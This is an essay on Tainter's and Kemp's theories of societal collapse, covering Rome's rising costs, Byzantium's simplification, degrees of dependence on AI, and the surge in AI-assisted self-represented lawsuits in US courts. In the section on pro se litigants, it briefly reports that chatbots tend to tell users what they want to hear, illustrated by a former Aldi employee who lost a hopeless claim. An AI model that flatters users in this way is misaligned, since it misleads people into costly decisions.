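# Lessons from historical collapses for a civilization that depends on AI

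## What collapse means and how far societies now depend on AI

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines societal collapse as the rapid loss of an established level of social, political or economic complexity. The Western Roman Empire and the Maya cities are familiar examples. Tainter traces attempts to explain collapse back more than 3,000 years and sorts the explanations into ten categories. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now spreading through offices, hospitals and governments. A society that hands part of its problem-solving to machines may be repeating what undid earlier ones, or it may be gaining a way to avoid collapse that they lacked.

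### The terms

Tainter set out his theory in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He defined collapse more briefly to McKenzie, in *Fragile, impermanent things*, as "a rapid simplification". A slow decline over many centuries does not qualify because it is not rapid.

Complexity here means the number of different parts, roles and rules in a society, and the organisation that holds them together. A city with bakers, surveyors, judges and a tax office is more complex than a village where every household grows its own food and settles its own quarrels. Archaeologists cannot observe complexity directly, so they look for its traces. Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023) lists the usual ones: social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, enforced law, monuments and art, flows of information, trade, and a single political unit over a wide territory. When most of these vanish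 or shrink sharply within a short time, a collapse has probably happened.

Luke Kemp, who studies extreme global risks at the University of Cambridge and wrote *Goliath's Curse* (2025), uses a somewhat different test. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he reserved the term "societal collapse" for cases in which several power structures fail together. If only the government falls, he calls it state failure; if only the economy does, he calls it economic collapse. Only a small share of the roughly 440 states in his initial set ended in societal collapse by this stricter definition. An AI fault that closed banks for a week would be a serious emergency, but it would not meet Tainter's or Kemp's test for collapse.

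The effects of the same collapse can also differ greatly from place to place. In Kemp's account, someone in a small town in Roman Britain could have seen the coins, soldiers, bath houses and spoken Latin disappear within one lifetime, while a peasant in Spain might have noticed little except that the tax collector spoke a new language. A loss of complexity doesn't always make people worse off, either. Kemp points to skeletons from after the fall of the Western Empire, which are taller and have fewer bone lesions. He concedes that this is partly a survivor effect, because labour is scarce and wages rise where fewer people remain. He is much less optimistic about the present. In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer reports Kemp's image of a "rungless ladder", on which each step up makes the eventual fall longer.

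Three further terms describe a society's condition before a shock. Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and adjust. For example, a resilient hospital that loses mains power keeps its operating theatres lit from generators and postpones routine appointments. It may be possible to measure resilience. Kemp cites work by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues on early farming societies in Europe and the south-western United States, where recovery from shocks slowed before the larger breakdowns.

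A brittle system works well in normal conditions but fails suddenly and widely outside them. For example, a factory that keeps only one day's stock of parts will soon stop if the only road to it floods. Low running costs can hide brittleness for years, because spare stock looks like waste until somebody needs it.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have learned through practice and have not written down. An experienced potter can feel when clay is too wet to throw, but could not write instructions that would let a beginner do the same on the first day. Such knowledge survives only as long as people keep practising it and others learn from them.

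### Four patterns in past breakdowns

Attempts to estimate a society's remaining life from its age, without studying the mechanisms of collapse, have reached opposite conclusions. Under Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that Sabin Roman reviews, each year a human institution survives increases its expected remaining life. Kemp and Scheffer's statistical analysis of past states found instead that a state's risk of ending rose for about 200 years and then stayed high. A related calculation by J. R. Gott gives humanity between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, a range too wide to guide any decision. None of these methods accounts for what a new technology would change.

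Single causes do not explain collapse much better. Sabin Roman objects to most popular explanations because droughts, invasions, epidemics and class conflicts struck the same societies repeatedly without destroying them. Societies often responded by expanding their administration. An adequate explanation must therefore show why a society could no longer survive the kind of shock it had survived before. Kemp divides risk into the hazard itself, a society's exposure to it, its vulnerability, and its response. Four historical patterns concern vulnerability and response, and each may have a counterpart in a society that relies on AI.

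Tainter studied complexity overload, in which societies respond to problems by adding offices, rules, specialists and tools until each addition creates more burden than benefit. AI could reduce the work and resources needed to solve problems, or it could equally become another layer that needs supervision, energy and repair.

A second vulnerability is dependence on specialists. Division of labour makes people more productive but less able to manage alone, so they rely on whatever connects the specialists, such as a palace, a market or a road network. If that link fails, even a competent weaver may have no wool. AI would create a similar vulnerability if many otherwise separate services depended on the same few models or data centres.

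Tacit skills can disappear while the society around them still looks healthy. A craft needs regular customers to keep its masters working and its apprentices training. Without those customers, the knowledge can disappear within a generation, and a later revival of demand will not bring it back by itself. When AI does the work that apprentices would have practiced on, they may learn less even though the craft still has customers.

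Elites may also fail to respond to dangers they can see, which Kemp attributes to oligarchy. As wealth and decision-making gather in fewer hands, the people in charge are increasingly those whom the danger reaches last and who would lose most from reform. They also tend to be a small, similar group that hears little disagreement. Kemp supports this with the archaeologist Peter Peregrine's research on societies that lived through a cooling of roughly one degree Celsius in late antiquity. The places that cooled most did not reliably change most, and more inclusive societies coped better. This evidence is suggestive, though inclusive societies may have differed in other ways too. Sabin Roman objects that bad elites are present in nearly every period, so their presence alone cannot explain why a society fell when it did. Kemp can reply that inequality builds up over time, which could help explain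 the timing.

The patterns also reinforce one another. A society that loses a skill depends more on its remaining specialists, and rulers who live far from the work may be slow to notice. Sabin Roman recommends tracing such loops rather than listing causes, advice that applies equally to Rome and to dependence on AI.

### Three degrees of dependence on AI

Much of modern life already stops when computers stop, but most of those computers do not run AI. They run older automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote, as in thermostats, payroll programs and the software that clears card payments. AI here means systems that learned their behaviour from data, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A power cut that empties the supermarkets is evidence of dependence on electricity and older automation, not on AI. Writers who treat the two kinds of software as one make present reliance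 on AI look deeper than their examples show. The difference also affects repair, because an engineer with a payroll program's source code can look up the rule that failed, while a language model has no comparable list of rules.

For AI proper, the simplest test is to imagine its removal for a week and ask what happens to the work.

- Work is slower without it. A translator who has AI write first drafts, but who translates equally well alone, loses some hours.
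- Work is worse without it. A radiology department whose model catches tumours that its doctors overlook can still read every scan, and will miss more of them.
- Work stops without it. A lender that has dismissed its credit officers and lets a model decide every application cannot lend until the model returns.

How much a workplace depends on AI is determined by how it organizes work around the tool, since all three of these workplaces could use the same model. It also depends on how long the tool is unavailable. The translator could manage without it for years, whereas the radiologists might adapt within months by reading each scan twice, which would take more staff.

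Adoption surveys are the usual evidence of how far AI has spread, but they can't show which degree of dependence is common. A company that reports using AI could belong to any of the three. Counts of weekly chatbot users include people who use them for minor tasks such as finding recipes. Even the share of large firms that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision) shows only how much work passes through AI, not whether anyone in the firm could still do that work. Better evidence would come from outages, drills in which staff work without the tool, and records of who still has the training.

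Chatbots built on large language models reached the general public only at the end of 2022, so most people who use them at work probably learned their jobs without them. Losing the tool should usually just slow these people down. This is a rough inference from dates rather than measurements, and it weakens every year as experienced staff retire and newcomers train with AI from the start.

A society can become more dependent on AI without anyone deciding that it should. An office can start using AI as a convenience, stop hiring juniors because there is less work, and later drop its old forms and checklists. It has then lost its manual fallback, meaning the people, tools and procedures that keep a service running without its automation. Each step saves money, and dependence can grow this way even if the software stays the same.

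In *The collapse of complex societies*, Butterick reports that Tainter doubted a country could simply choose to slow its growth to avoid collapse, because complex societies compete and one that slowed down could be dominated by another. Firms and governments that might prefer to keep more work for people rather than hand it to AI plausibly face the same pressure.

### Three answers to the main question

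Kemp gives the best-known version of the view that history is a warning. He uses the term "Goliath" for a society made of hierarchies that some people impose on others by violence. Goliaths grow where rulers have resources that are easy to see, steal and store, weapons that a small group can monopolise, and subjects who cannot easily leave. Grain, bronze swords and river valleys once met those conditions, and data, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would meet them in the future he calls the "Silicon Goliath". Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* reports his view that, without stronger checks, innovations such as AI are more likely to accelerate problems than to solve them. He proposes giving ordinary people more say, for instance through citizen juries briefed by experts.

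This is mainly a warning about who controls AI. Whether people could still work without AI is a separate question, and even a democratic country could find that it can't. The two concerns overlap when a population cannot run its hospitals or courts without systems that a few owners control. That population has lost one way to escape the owners' power, which is close to what Kemp means by caged land. Applying his idea to AI extends his argument, and it would hold only where work stops without AI.

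Other writers base warnings on Tainter's theory. Paul Arbair, the pen name of a policy consultant, argues in Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026) that industrial society is caught in the same dynamic as its predecessors. In Arbair's account, cheap fossil energy made more complexity possible, which created problems that demanded more energy, and the supply has limits. The indi.ca blog post *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse* applies the idea to AI specifically, describing it as added complication on top of existing technology that leaves civilization more fragile. The post's conclusion needs more support, because in Tainter's theory added complexity often brings net benefits, sometimes for centuries, and trouble begins only when the returns fall. To show that AI fits the pattern, one would have to show that its burdens outweigh its benefits.

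The hopeful answer starts from the same theory. If societies break down because solving problems takes too many resources, then a technology that greatly reduces the resources needed should help. Such hopes often rest on a comparison made by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. As Nate Hagens explains in The Great Simplification's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026), Amodei likens very powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. The comparison concerns ability. To conclude that AI would let societies escape Tainter's dynamic, one must also assume that expertise is what societies lack, that institutions will act on good advice, and that the new solutions will not create equally burdensome problems. Hagens himself goes on to discuss the incentives, constraints and fragilities of the world that AI is entering. Kemp allows that technical fixes might avert catastrophe,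 and even that dangerous AI systems might be made safe, but he expects the survivors of that scenario to live with less freedom.

The ancient cases may also be a poor guide. Tainter has observed that explanations of collapse gain and lose popularity "according to the issues of the day", so people preoccupied with AI may well read automation into the fall of Rome. Kemp criticises the habit of drawing lessons from a few striking and untypical places, and Wismayer notes that later work has debunked the popular account that Easter Island's society destroyed itself by cutting down its trees. Earlier collapses also stayed within regions, while present-day economies are connected across the world. Historians have more detailed objections, but these are enough to rule out any direct forecast from Rome to the present. They apply less to using a past case to show how a mechanism worked, then using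 modern evidence to test whether the same mechanism is present.

Tainter himself gives reason for caution. Arbair finds him reluctant to apply his theory to current events, even in interviews from August 2025 and February 2026, and thinks the reason is scholarly, since a few years of news cannot confirm or refute a thesis about ancient societies over long periods. In the notes to Planet Critical's *Why Complex Societies Collapse* (2025), the host reports with some surprise that Tainter said there is nothing special about today's world. Gilbert, writing for Utah State University, where Tainter spent much of his career, describes his outlook as "measured optimism". Yet Tainter also wrote that once returns on complexity decline, collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood" given enough time. The two positions are compatible if nobody can yet tell where a living society stands on the curve of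 returns on complexity.

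## The rising cost of solving problems in Rome and Byzantium

Tainter's 1988 book bases its theory of collapse on four propositions. The first is that societies are organisations for solving problems. The second is that they need energy to keep running, most of which came from human labour before fossil fuels. The third is that more complex societies need more resources per person. The fourth, on which most of the argument depends, is that adding complexity often reaches a point of diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort solves less than the one before.

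### How added complexity stops paying

Suppose a kingdom suffers poor harvests and digs canals. The canals need overseers, and farmers have to produce more grain to feed them. Full granaries attract raiders, so the king raises an army, which also has to be fed. Taxes go up, and when people complain, the king pays for festivals to please them or guards to frighten them. In Tainter's account, growth in one part of a society leads to growth in the others, and each addition needs upkeep for as long as it exists.

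Returns fall mainly because people try the cheapest solutions first. In *Social complexity and sustainability*, Tainter (2006) compares this to picking the lowest fruit before climbing the tree. The kingdom's first canal will cross flat ground beside the river, while its tenth may have to cut through a hill. Some spending also stops bringing new benefits. Once the people of Rome expected free grain, an emperor gained little extra loyalty by handing it out but risked a riot if he stopped.

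This can happen without anyone being foolish, because each step is small, seems affordable and usually solves the problem at hand. The harm comes from the combined upkeep of all the steps, and it may take decades or centuries to show.

Tainter draws the theory as a curve, with complexity along the bottom and its benefits up the side. The curve rises steeply, flattens to a peak and then falls. In an invented example, a river district hires flood wardens in groups of ten, and each group eats 30 cartloads of grain a year.

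| Wardens | Grain they eat | Grain they save | Change in grain saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 100 | +100 |
| 20 | 60 | 150 | +50 |
| 30 | 90 | 160 | +10 |
| 40 | 120 | 150 | −10 |

The second group saves less than the first but still more than it eats. The third group eats 30 cartloads and saves only ten, though the total saved is still rising. With the fourth group the total falls, because the district has taken too many workers from the fields. The wardens now eat twice as much as 20 wardens did, and the district saves the same 150 cartloads. Tainter thinks a society at this stage is in serious danger, but that the risk starts growing much earlier, when returns first begin to fall.

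Large societies always have some local crop failure or border raid to deal with, and they can plan for these. A great plague or invasion requires reserves such as stored grain, spare farmland or hoarded silver. A society with falling returns on solving problems is at greater risk because it tends to have already used those reserves to cover routine expenses.

Suppose a state's reserves are large enough that each decade carries only a 5 percent chance of a shock it cannot survive. It then has about a 60 percent chance of lasting a century. If smaller reserves raise the danger to 15 percent per decade, that chance drops to about 20 percent, even if the shocks themselves are the same.

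A state can also lose its people's support. When taxes rise while roads decay and frontiers go undefended, a province may do better on its own, and an overtaxed farmer has little reason to fight for the government.

### Rome after the conquests

In the last two centuries BC, Rome made conquered peoples pay for much of its growth. After seizing the Macedonian king's treasury in 167 BC, Rome could stop taxing its own citizens. The annexation of Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, raised the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces in 130 BC. Pompey's conquest of Syria raised the budget to 340 million in 63 BC. Julius Caesar took so much gold from Gaul that gold lost 36 percent of its value.

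A conqueror can empty a province's treasury only once, and afterwards has to pay for governing and defending the province out of its yearly harvests. According to Tainter, Spain and Macedonia cost Rome more than they brought in. Rome also ran out of profitable places to conquer. The Parthian Empire to the east was strong and far from the sea, and the lands beyond the northern frontier were too poor to repay an invasion. Augustus, the first emperor, largely ended the expansion. His successors had to run the empire mostly on taxes from farming, which left little to spare in a crisis.

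The reign of Marcus Aurelius (161–180) shows how a state can use up its reserves. His predecessor left a surplus of 675 million denarii, the main Roman silver coin. A plague then killed up to a third of the people in some areas over about 15 years, while Germanic tribes attacked in the north. Marcus Aurelius spent the surplus, auctioned imperial valuables, raised new taxes and put less silver in the coins.

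Emperors had been debasing the coinage for a century, mixing copper into the silver to make more coins from the same amount of silver. Nero began in AD 64, when he had to pay for a war with Parthia and for rebuilding Rome after the Great Fire. He cut the denarius from 98 to 93 percent silver, according to Tainter's 2006 article. The table combines reign averages from Tainter's 1988 book with the start and end points from Butcher's *Debasement and the decline of Rome*. The last two rows refer to the antoninianus, a larger silver coin that the emperor Caracalla introduced in 215 and that later replaced the denarius.

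| Emperor | Reign | Silver in the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Augustus | 27 BC–AD 14 | practically pure |
| Nero | 54–68 | 91.8% |
| Vespasian | 69–79 | 84.9% |
| Trajan | 98–117 | 85.4% |
| Marcus Aurelius | 161–180 | 76.2% |
| Septimius Severus | 193–211 | 58.3% |
| Gallienus | 260–268 | under 5% |
| Claudius II | 268–270 | almost pure copper |

At Severus's standard, a pound of silver made about 1.7 times as many coins as it would have if coins of the same weight were pure silver. Much of the money went to soldiers, whose yearly pay rose from 225 denarii under Augustus to 750 by 235, though the later coins held much less silver. The denarius's silver content fell unevenly, and Domitian, for instance, restored it to about 91 percent in the 80s and 90s.

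Tainter treats debasement of the coinage as a hidden tax that let emperors pass the cost of a crisis to later generations as inflation. Butcher accepts that the coins lost their silver but questions the rest of this account, which he traces through a long line of scholars, including Tainter. The main debasement ran from 194 to 270, and the surviving price evidence does not show matching inflation. The clearest early jump in prices comes from Egypt in 274–275, after the coins had lost most of their silver.

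Emperors may also have debased the coinage for reasons other than debt. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen thought Nero's change helped keep silver coins workable alongside gold ones. Historians usually assume that the antoninianus was valued at two denarii, which would make it a debasement from the start, but no ancient text gives its value.

Butcher suspects that modern experience shaped the usual account of Roman coinage. In a 1923 catalogue, the coin expert Harold Mattingly valued the antoninianus at one and a half denarii. By 1927, after Germany's hyperinflation, he was confident that it was worth two. If Butcher is right, the coins alone cannot prove that Rome was steadily going bankrupt, and Tainter's argument depends more on evidence about the army, taxes and farmland.

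### A larger state and fewer farmers

Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire nearly fell apart. Tainter counts at least 27 recognised emperors in those years and at least twice as many usurpers. There were also invasions and a second plague. Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, and Constantine soon after him rescued the empire by building a much bigger state. The army grew from just over 300,000 soldiers before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000 under these two emperors, and to 650,000 by the end of the fourth century.

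Diocletian also divided the provinces into smaller ones, which gave governors less power to rebel. He shared the throne among four rulers, each with his own court and officials. The civil service may have doubled during his reign, and by the fifth century it had more than 30,000 members. Even so, Tainter estimates that the new administration cost only about as much as two or three extra legions. Most of the added expense went to soldiers, and cavalry was particularly expensive because feeding a horse cost as much as feeding a man.

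At best, this spending preserved what Rome already had. It won no new provinces or treasure, so costs rose steeply while benefits stayed level.

Farmers paid most of Rome's rising costs. Diocletian's system taxed land and people at fixed rates, with little allowance for poor soil or a bad harvest. Owners owed tax even on fields that nobody was farming. Officials kept using old population counts, so a village that had lost people still had to pay tax for them. A small owner paid about a third of his crop in tax and could save nothing for a bad year. When one came, he borrowed, and eventually he might lose the land to his creditor and stay on as a tenant, paying half the crop in rent. By 332 the law bound such tenants to the estates where they worked.

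Under the emperor Valens (364–378), between a third and a half of the farmland in some provinces lay abandoned. Tainter sides with people of the time who blamed taxes. Every abandoned farm left fewer people to share the tax burden, which made the next farm harder to keep. He argues that worn-out soil is a poor explanation, because abandonment was just as severe in Egypt, where the Nile renewed the soil every year. Barbarian raids don't fit well either, since the provinces that suffered most from them were not always the ones with the most deserted land. Labour was certainly short, but that doesn't fully explain the abandonment, since some owners gave up estates that still had workers on them.

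This is the best Roman evidence for Tainter's theory, though it has weaknesses. He took the figures from older historians such as A. H. M. Jones, and some of the tax evidence consists of complaints, which may be exaggerated. Many people seem to have given up on the state. Some Balkan miners joined the Visigoths in 378, and parts of Gaul welcomed the invaders. In 476 the government in Italy could no longer pay its Germanic troops, who deposed the last Western emperor.

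It is debatable whether Roman rule in the West ended quickly enough to count as a collapse, which by Tainter's definition takes no more than a few decades. Ross (1993) objects in *Look upon my works, ye mighty, and despair* that the end was neither so sudden nor so impoverishing. He traces the popular picture of ruin to writers who had reasons to exaggerate it. Paul the Deacon, for example, described a deserted Italy partly to justify the Lombards' presence there. Tainter himself notes that the first Germanic kings kept much of the Roman civil administration and that the Senate continued to meet.

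The political side of the collapse fits his definition best, because the Western army dwindled to nothing in the 20 years after 455. Daily life changed faster in some regions than in others, and pottery and building declined unusually badly in Britain.

### How Byzantium survived by simplifying

The eastern half of the empire went through the same reforms under Diocletian and bore similar costs, yet it outlived the West by almost a thousand years. Complexity alone would not easily explain this difference. Tainter argues that the East got a better return on its spending. It held the older, richer and more populous provinces, while the West had about a third of the East's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long. Valens also stopped taxes from rising in the East and later lowered them slightly.

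This answer is reasonable, but it relies heavily on wealth and geography. Complexity may have weakened both halves of the empire, and the West then had less money and more enemies.

The East, which historians usually call the Byzantine Empire, had reconquered North Africa and most of Italy by 541. That year bubonic plague arrived and killed between a quarter and a third of the population. Early in the next century Persia took Syria, Palestine and Egypt. The emperor Heraclius halved pay in 616, debased the currency and eventually won those provinces back, but the 26-year war exhausted the empire. Arab armies defeated the Byzantines in 636 and then permanently took the same three provinces, which were the empire's richest.

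The Byzantine emperors could hardly enlarge the state as Diocletian had, because too few taxpayers were left to support it. In Tainter's account, they made it smaller and cheaper instead. Around 659 they halved military pay again, to a quarter of its old level, but still could not afford it. They then gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service, so the army largely fed itself. With fewer wages to pay, the treasury needed less administration, and provincial civil government merged into the military. Tainter thinks the soldiers also fought better because they were defending their own farms and families.

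Cities across Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. But the Byzantine Empire survived. It regained Greece and the southern Balkans during the eighth century and nearly doubled in size after 840. By the early eleventh century, in Tainter's judgement, it was the leading power in Europe and the Near East.

Historians dispute the dating of the army reforms, and some think soldiers' landholding developed over a much longer period. If so, the empire may have ended up with a cheaper army as its money ran out, without any emperor planning it. The pay cuts would still show a state reducing its costs under pressure, but Byzantium would be a weaker example of deliberate reform. Nearly two centuries also passed between Tainter's date for the land grants and the main expansion, so the expansion may have had other causes.

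The Byzantine case also shows that simplification can be hard to distinguish from collapse. The empire lost territory, cities, learning and specialised offices, all losses that Tainter lists as signs of collapse. The main difference from the West was that Byzantium's central government survived and could still direct an army.

### Three outcomes and the problem of proof

Tainter draws from these histories three possible outcomes for a society whose problems take more and more resources to solve. It can keep committing more resources until it collapses, as the Western Empire did. It can simplify, as Byzantium did, though he considers this very rare among complex societies. Or it can keep growing more complex by finding new energy to support that growth.

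His example of continued growth is Europe after 1500, where rival states were locked in arms races. Siege guns made castles obsolete, so cities built thick, low walls with projecting bastions. Siena spent so much on them that it had no money left for an army, and Florence annexed it. Several states' armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700, while the wars mostly ended in stalemate. Under the theory, these states should have been heading for trouble, but they escaped because they drew on the produce of overseas colonies and later on coal, oil and nuclear power.

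New sources of energy restore high returns on added complexity for a time. Roman plunder did the same on a smaller scale until it ran out. Tainter credits Europe's success partly to ingenuity and partly to luck, because the new resources happened to be available. He does not expect innovation to eliminate diminishing returns, since he finds them in research as well.

Tainter's theory is harder to test than to illustrate. To place Rome on the curve, a historian would need yearly figures for the costs and benefits of its complexity. Tainter says that no collapsed ancient society kept such records, which makes a quantitative test impossible. Army size and tax rates can stand in for cost, but benefits such as peace or safe roads are much harder to count. A historian also risks arguing in a circle by inferring from the collapse that returns must have fallen, then using the falling returns to explain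 the collapse.

*The Growth and Decline of the Western Roman Empire* (Roman and Palmer, 2019) models part of this history with equations. In the model, the army grows while coins are more than half silver and shrinks when they are less. A large army and good coins add territory. Expansion raises the silver content of the coins until the empire reaches 2.5 million square kilometres. Beyond that size the coins lose silver, and eventually the army and territory shrink too.

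Left alone, Roman and Palmer's model of the empire keeps swinging between growth and decline, and the swings don't get smaller over time. They conclude that the best policy would have been to stop debasing the coinage and shrink both army and territory under Marcus Aurelius. They think this could probably have prolonged the empire by several centuries, whereas Tainter wrote that collapse was "in the end inevitable".

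The model cannot settle that disagreement. Its debasement figures come from Tainter, and its settings were chosen to fit the historical record, so a good match is not independent support for his theory. It also includes no comparison with the East. Most importantly, it omits Rome's enemies. Marcus Aurelius spent much of his reign fighting Germanic tribes, and the model cannot be used to test whether a smaller army would have held them back.

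## How AI changes the load on courts, regulators and laboratories

AI could reverse the diminishing returns in Tainter's theory by reducing the effort needed to solve problems. But most public work involves several people in sequence, and a tool that speeds up one person's part may leave more work for the next. For example, a chatbot can help someone write a lawsuit in an afternoon, which may leave judges with more cases to decide.

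### Cheaper drafting, same review

Suppose a court receives 1,000 lawsuits a year, and each takes 40 hours to draft and 10 hours for the court to review. AI then cuts drafting to two hours. Because suing is much easier, the number of lawsuits doubles. In the last row of the table, the court also uses AI, and its staff spend two hours per case checking the result.

| | Lawsuits | Drafting hours | Court hours | Total hours |
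|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| AI drafts | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| AI drafts and reviews | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

When only the drafting changes, total work falls by more than half, but the court's work doubles. If the court has staff for only 10,000 hours a year, it can decide 1,000 cases, and another 1,000 join the queue each year. After three years, 3,000 people are waiting.

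Whether this is a better return depends on whose hours are counted. Suppose 300 of the original 1,000 lawsuits won someone a remedy they deserved, and 100 of the additional 1,000 would do so if the court had enough staff to hear them. Remedies per 1,000 hours of work would then rise from six to about 17 counting everyone's hours, but fall from 30 to 20 counting only the court's.

Automating the review removes the bottleneck, at least at first, by cutting the court's work to 4,000 hours, less than before AI. But shorter waits may attract more lawsuits, and 5,000 of them would fill the original 10,000 hours again. Correcting mistakes also takes time. If the AI gets 5 percent of the 2,000 cases wrong and each error leads to a 30-hour appeal, the court has 3,000 more hours of work. The saving is still large, but this calculation leaves out people who wrongly lose and never appeal.

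### Lawsuits filed without a lawyer

Anyone may sue in American federal courts without a lawyer, which is known as filing pro se, but difficult paperwork used to deter most people. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined records of more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases filed since 2005. For nearly two decades, about 11 percent of cases were pro se. The share reached 14.5 percent in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025.

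The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was strongest in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is setting out the facts in a standard form. Patent and securities cases, which need years of expert work, hardly changed. Filings by lawyers held steady, so many of the new litigants probably would not have sued before.

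A court's docket has an entry for each motion, reply or order in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases, in which a party has no lawyer, had 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Much of that increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers had 23 percent more entries each, perhaps because law firms use AI too.

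Surprisingly, pro se cases took no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic. Court staff may be working harder or giving each document less attention, but the docket records do not show which.

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a case in which one man's use of AI added to a court's work. Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old from Minnesota, sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge after the divorce. The court dismissed his first, handwritten complaint within a month. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 additional filings. Staff had to read and catalogue each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz considers such filings "an existential threat to the federal courts".

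State courts hear more than 90 percent of American cases, and AI may have spread further there. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. Filings by people without lawyers have also risen sharply in Australia's Federal Court. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* attributes much of that increase to appeals by people who had already lost in a lower court or tribunal. If so, AI may be helping people prolong old disputes as well as start new ones.

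### How much of the increase comes from AI

Shah and Levy argue that the long stability before 2022 makes the later increase hard to explain without AI. They do not claim to have proved that AI caused it, because everyone gained access to chatbots at once and there is no comparable group of people without them.

They also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019, through a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and has too few from people without lawyers, so the share among the latter could be higher.

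Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. In 2025 the federal government also cut back consumer and civil rights enforcement, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. The response also gives reasons to doubt the detector. Such tools can wrongly flag people writing in a second language, and the accuracy test that Shah and Levy cite did not use legal documents.

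The debt explanation does not fit the figures well. People who fall behind on debts usually end up as defendants, yet the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, but the pro se share had already risen by three percentage points in the year ending September 2024. The detector flagged almost none of the older complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI text.

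Even so, AI may not account for the whole increase. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used much of the same federal data and found a similar rise. It then scored pro se complaints in civil rights and a broad group of other statutory cases for three traits common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court form, the share with high scores was 13.9 percentage points higher than before ChatGPT.

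Over the same period, filings by plaintiffs without lawyers rose 55 percent above their old average, so the increase makes up about a third of the later filings. Visible AI writing therefore seems to account for less than half of the growth, although the two figures describe somewhat different sets of cases. Many people may use AI in ways that leave no trace, such as asking whether they have a claim. Other causes probably also contributed.

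Total caseloads are even weaker evidence of AI's effect. Colorado's federal court used to receive about 3,500 civil cases a year, and its chief magistrate judge, Scott Varholak, expects 7,000 in 2026. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that he blames both AI-assisted filings and petitions from people in immigration detention. About 100 of these petitions arrive each week, which alone would account for the entire increase within eight months.

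The federal court in Vermont provides more direct evidence of AI's role. Filings there by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to make the government process delayed applications. Online guides told them to file in Vermont because its court was fast, and to draft the petition with Microsoft's free chatbot, which made it easy to sue.

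### More cases, similar odds

Pro se litigants don't seem to win more often than before. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that dismissals rose from 60 to 63 percent, settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent, and clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Clear wins stayed below 1 percent. Georgetown Law's response treats the increase in settlements and the drop in losses as an improvement, whereas Shah and Levy consider the overall pattern stable.

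Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that resembled AI writing with others from the same years. The AI-like complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. Yet judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest, and more of them ended before the defendant had answered. Among cases that reached a judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the AI-like ones and 8.4 percent of the others, but the first figure represents three wins in 47 judgments, too few to tell whether the rates differ.

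This evidence suggests that a well-formatted complaint with plenty of citations is no longer much of a sign that its author has a good case, which makes it harder for a judge to decide what to read closely. It does not show that AI makes a complaint worse, because the people who used it may have had weaker cases to begin with, more of them appeared to be suing for the first time, and many recent cases are still open.

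A lawyer would often tell someone with a hopeless claim not to sue. Australian researchers writing in the Hindustan Times point out that lawyers have a duty to give unwelcome advice, while chatbots are much more prone to telling users what they want to hear. The researchers describe a former Aldi employee who relied on AI-generated arguments in a hopeless unfair dismissal claim and had to pay A$1,230 in costs.

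But with many more cases, similar odds still mean that more people get something. Pro se settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Dismissals rose too, from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) described this trade-off in advance. Most people with a legal claim never pursue it because of the barriers, and AI may let many of them into court while making it harder for courts to deliver justice once they arrive. Levy told 404 Media that wider access to the courts may also mean a longer wait to get in (*People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*).

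By these figures, pro se settlements grew about 2.3 times while pro se docket entries per court grew about 2.6 times, so courts were handling slightly more paper for each settlement than before. This is a crude measure of the courts' return on their work, because one entry may take a minute and another a week, and a settlement isn't always a fair result. The courts' return may have fallen slightly, while litigants who once could not have sued at all may be much better off.

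### Letting judges use AI

Courts can't easily add judges to handle a heavier load. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and it last expanded their number substantially in 1990. Current guidance also bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

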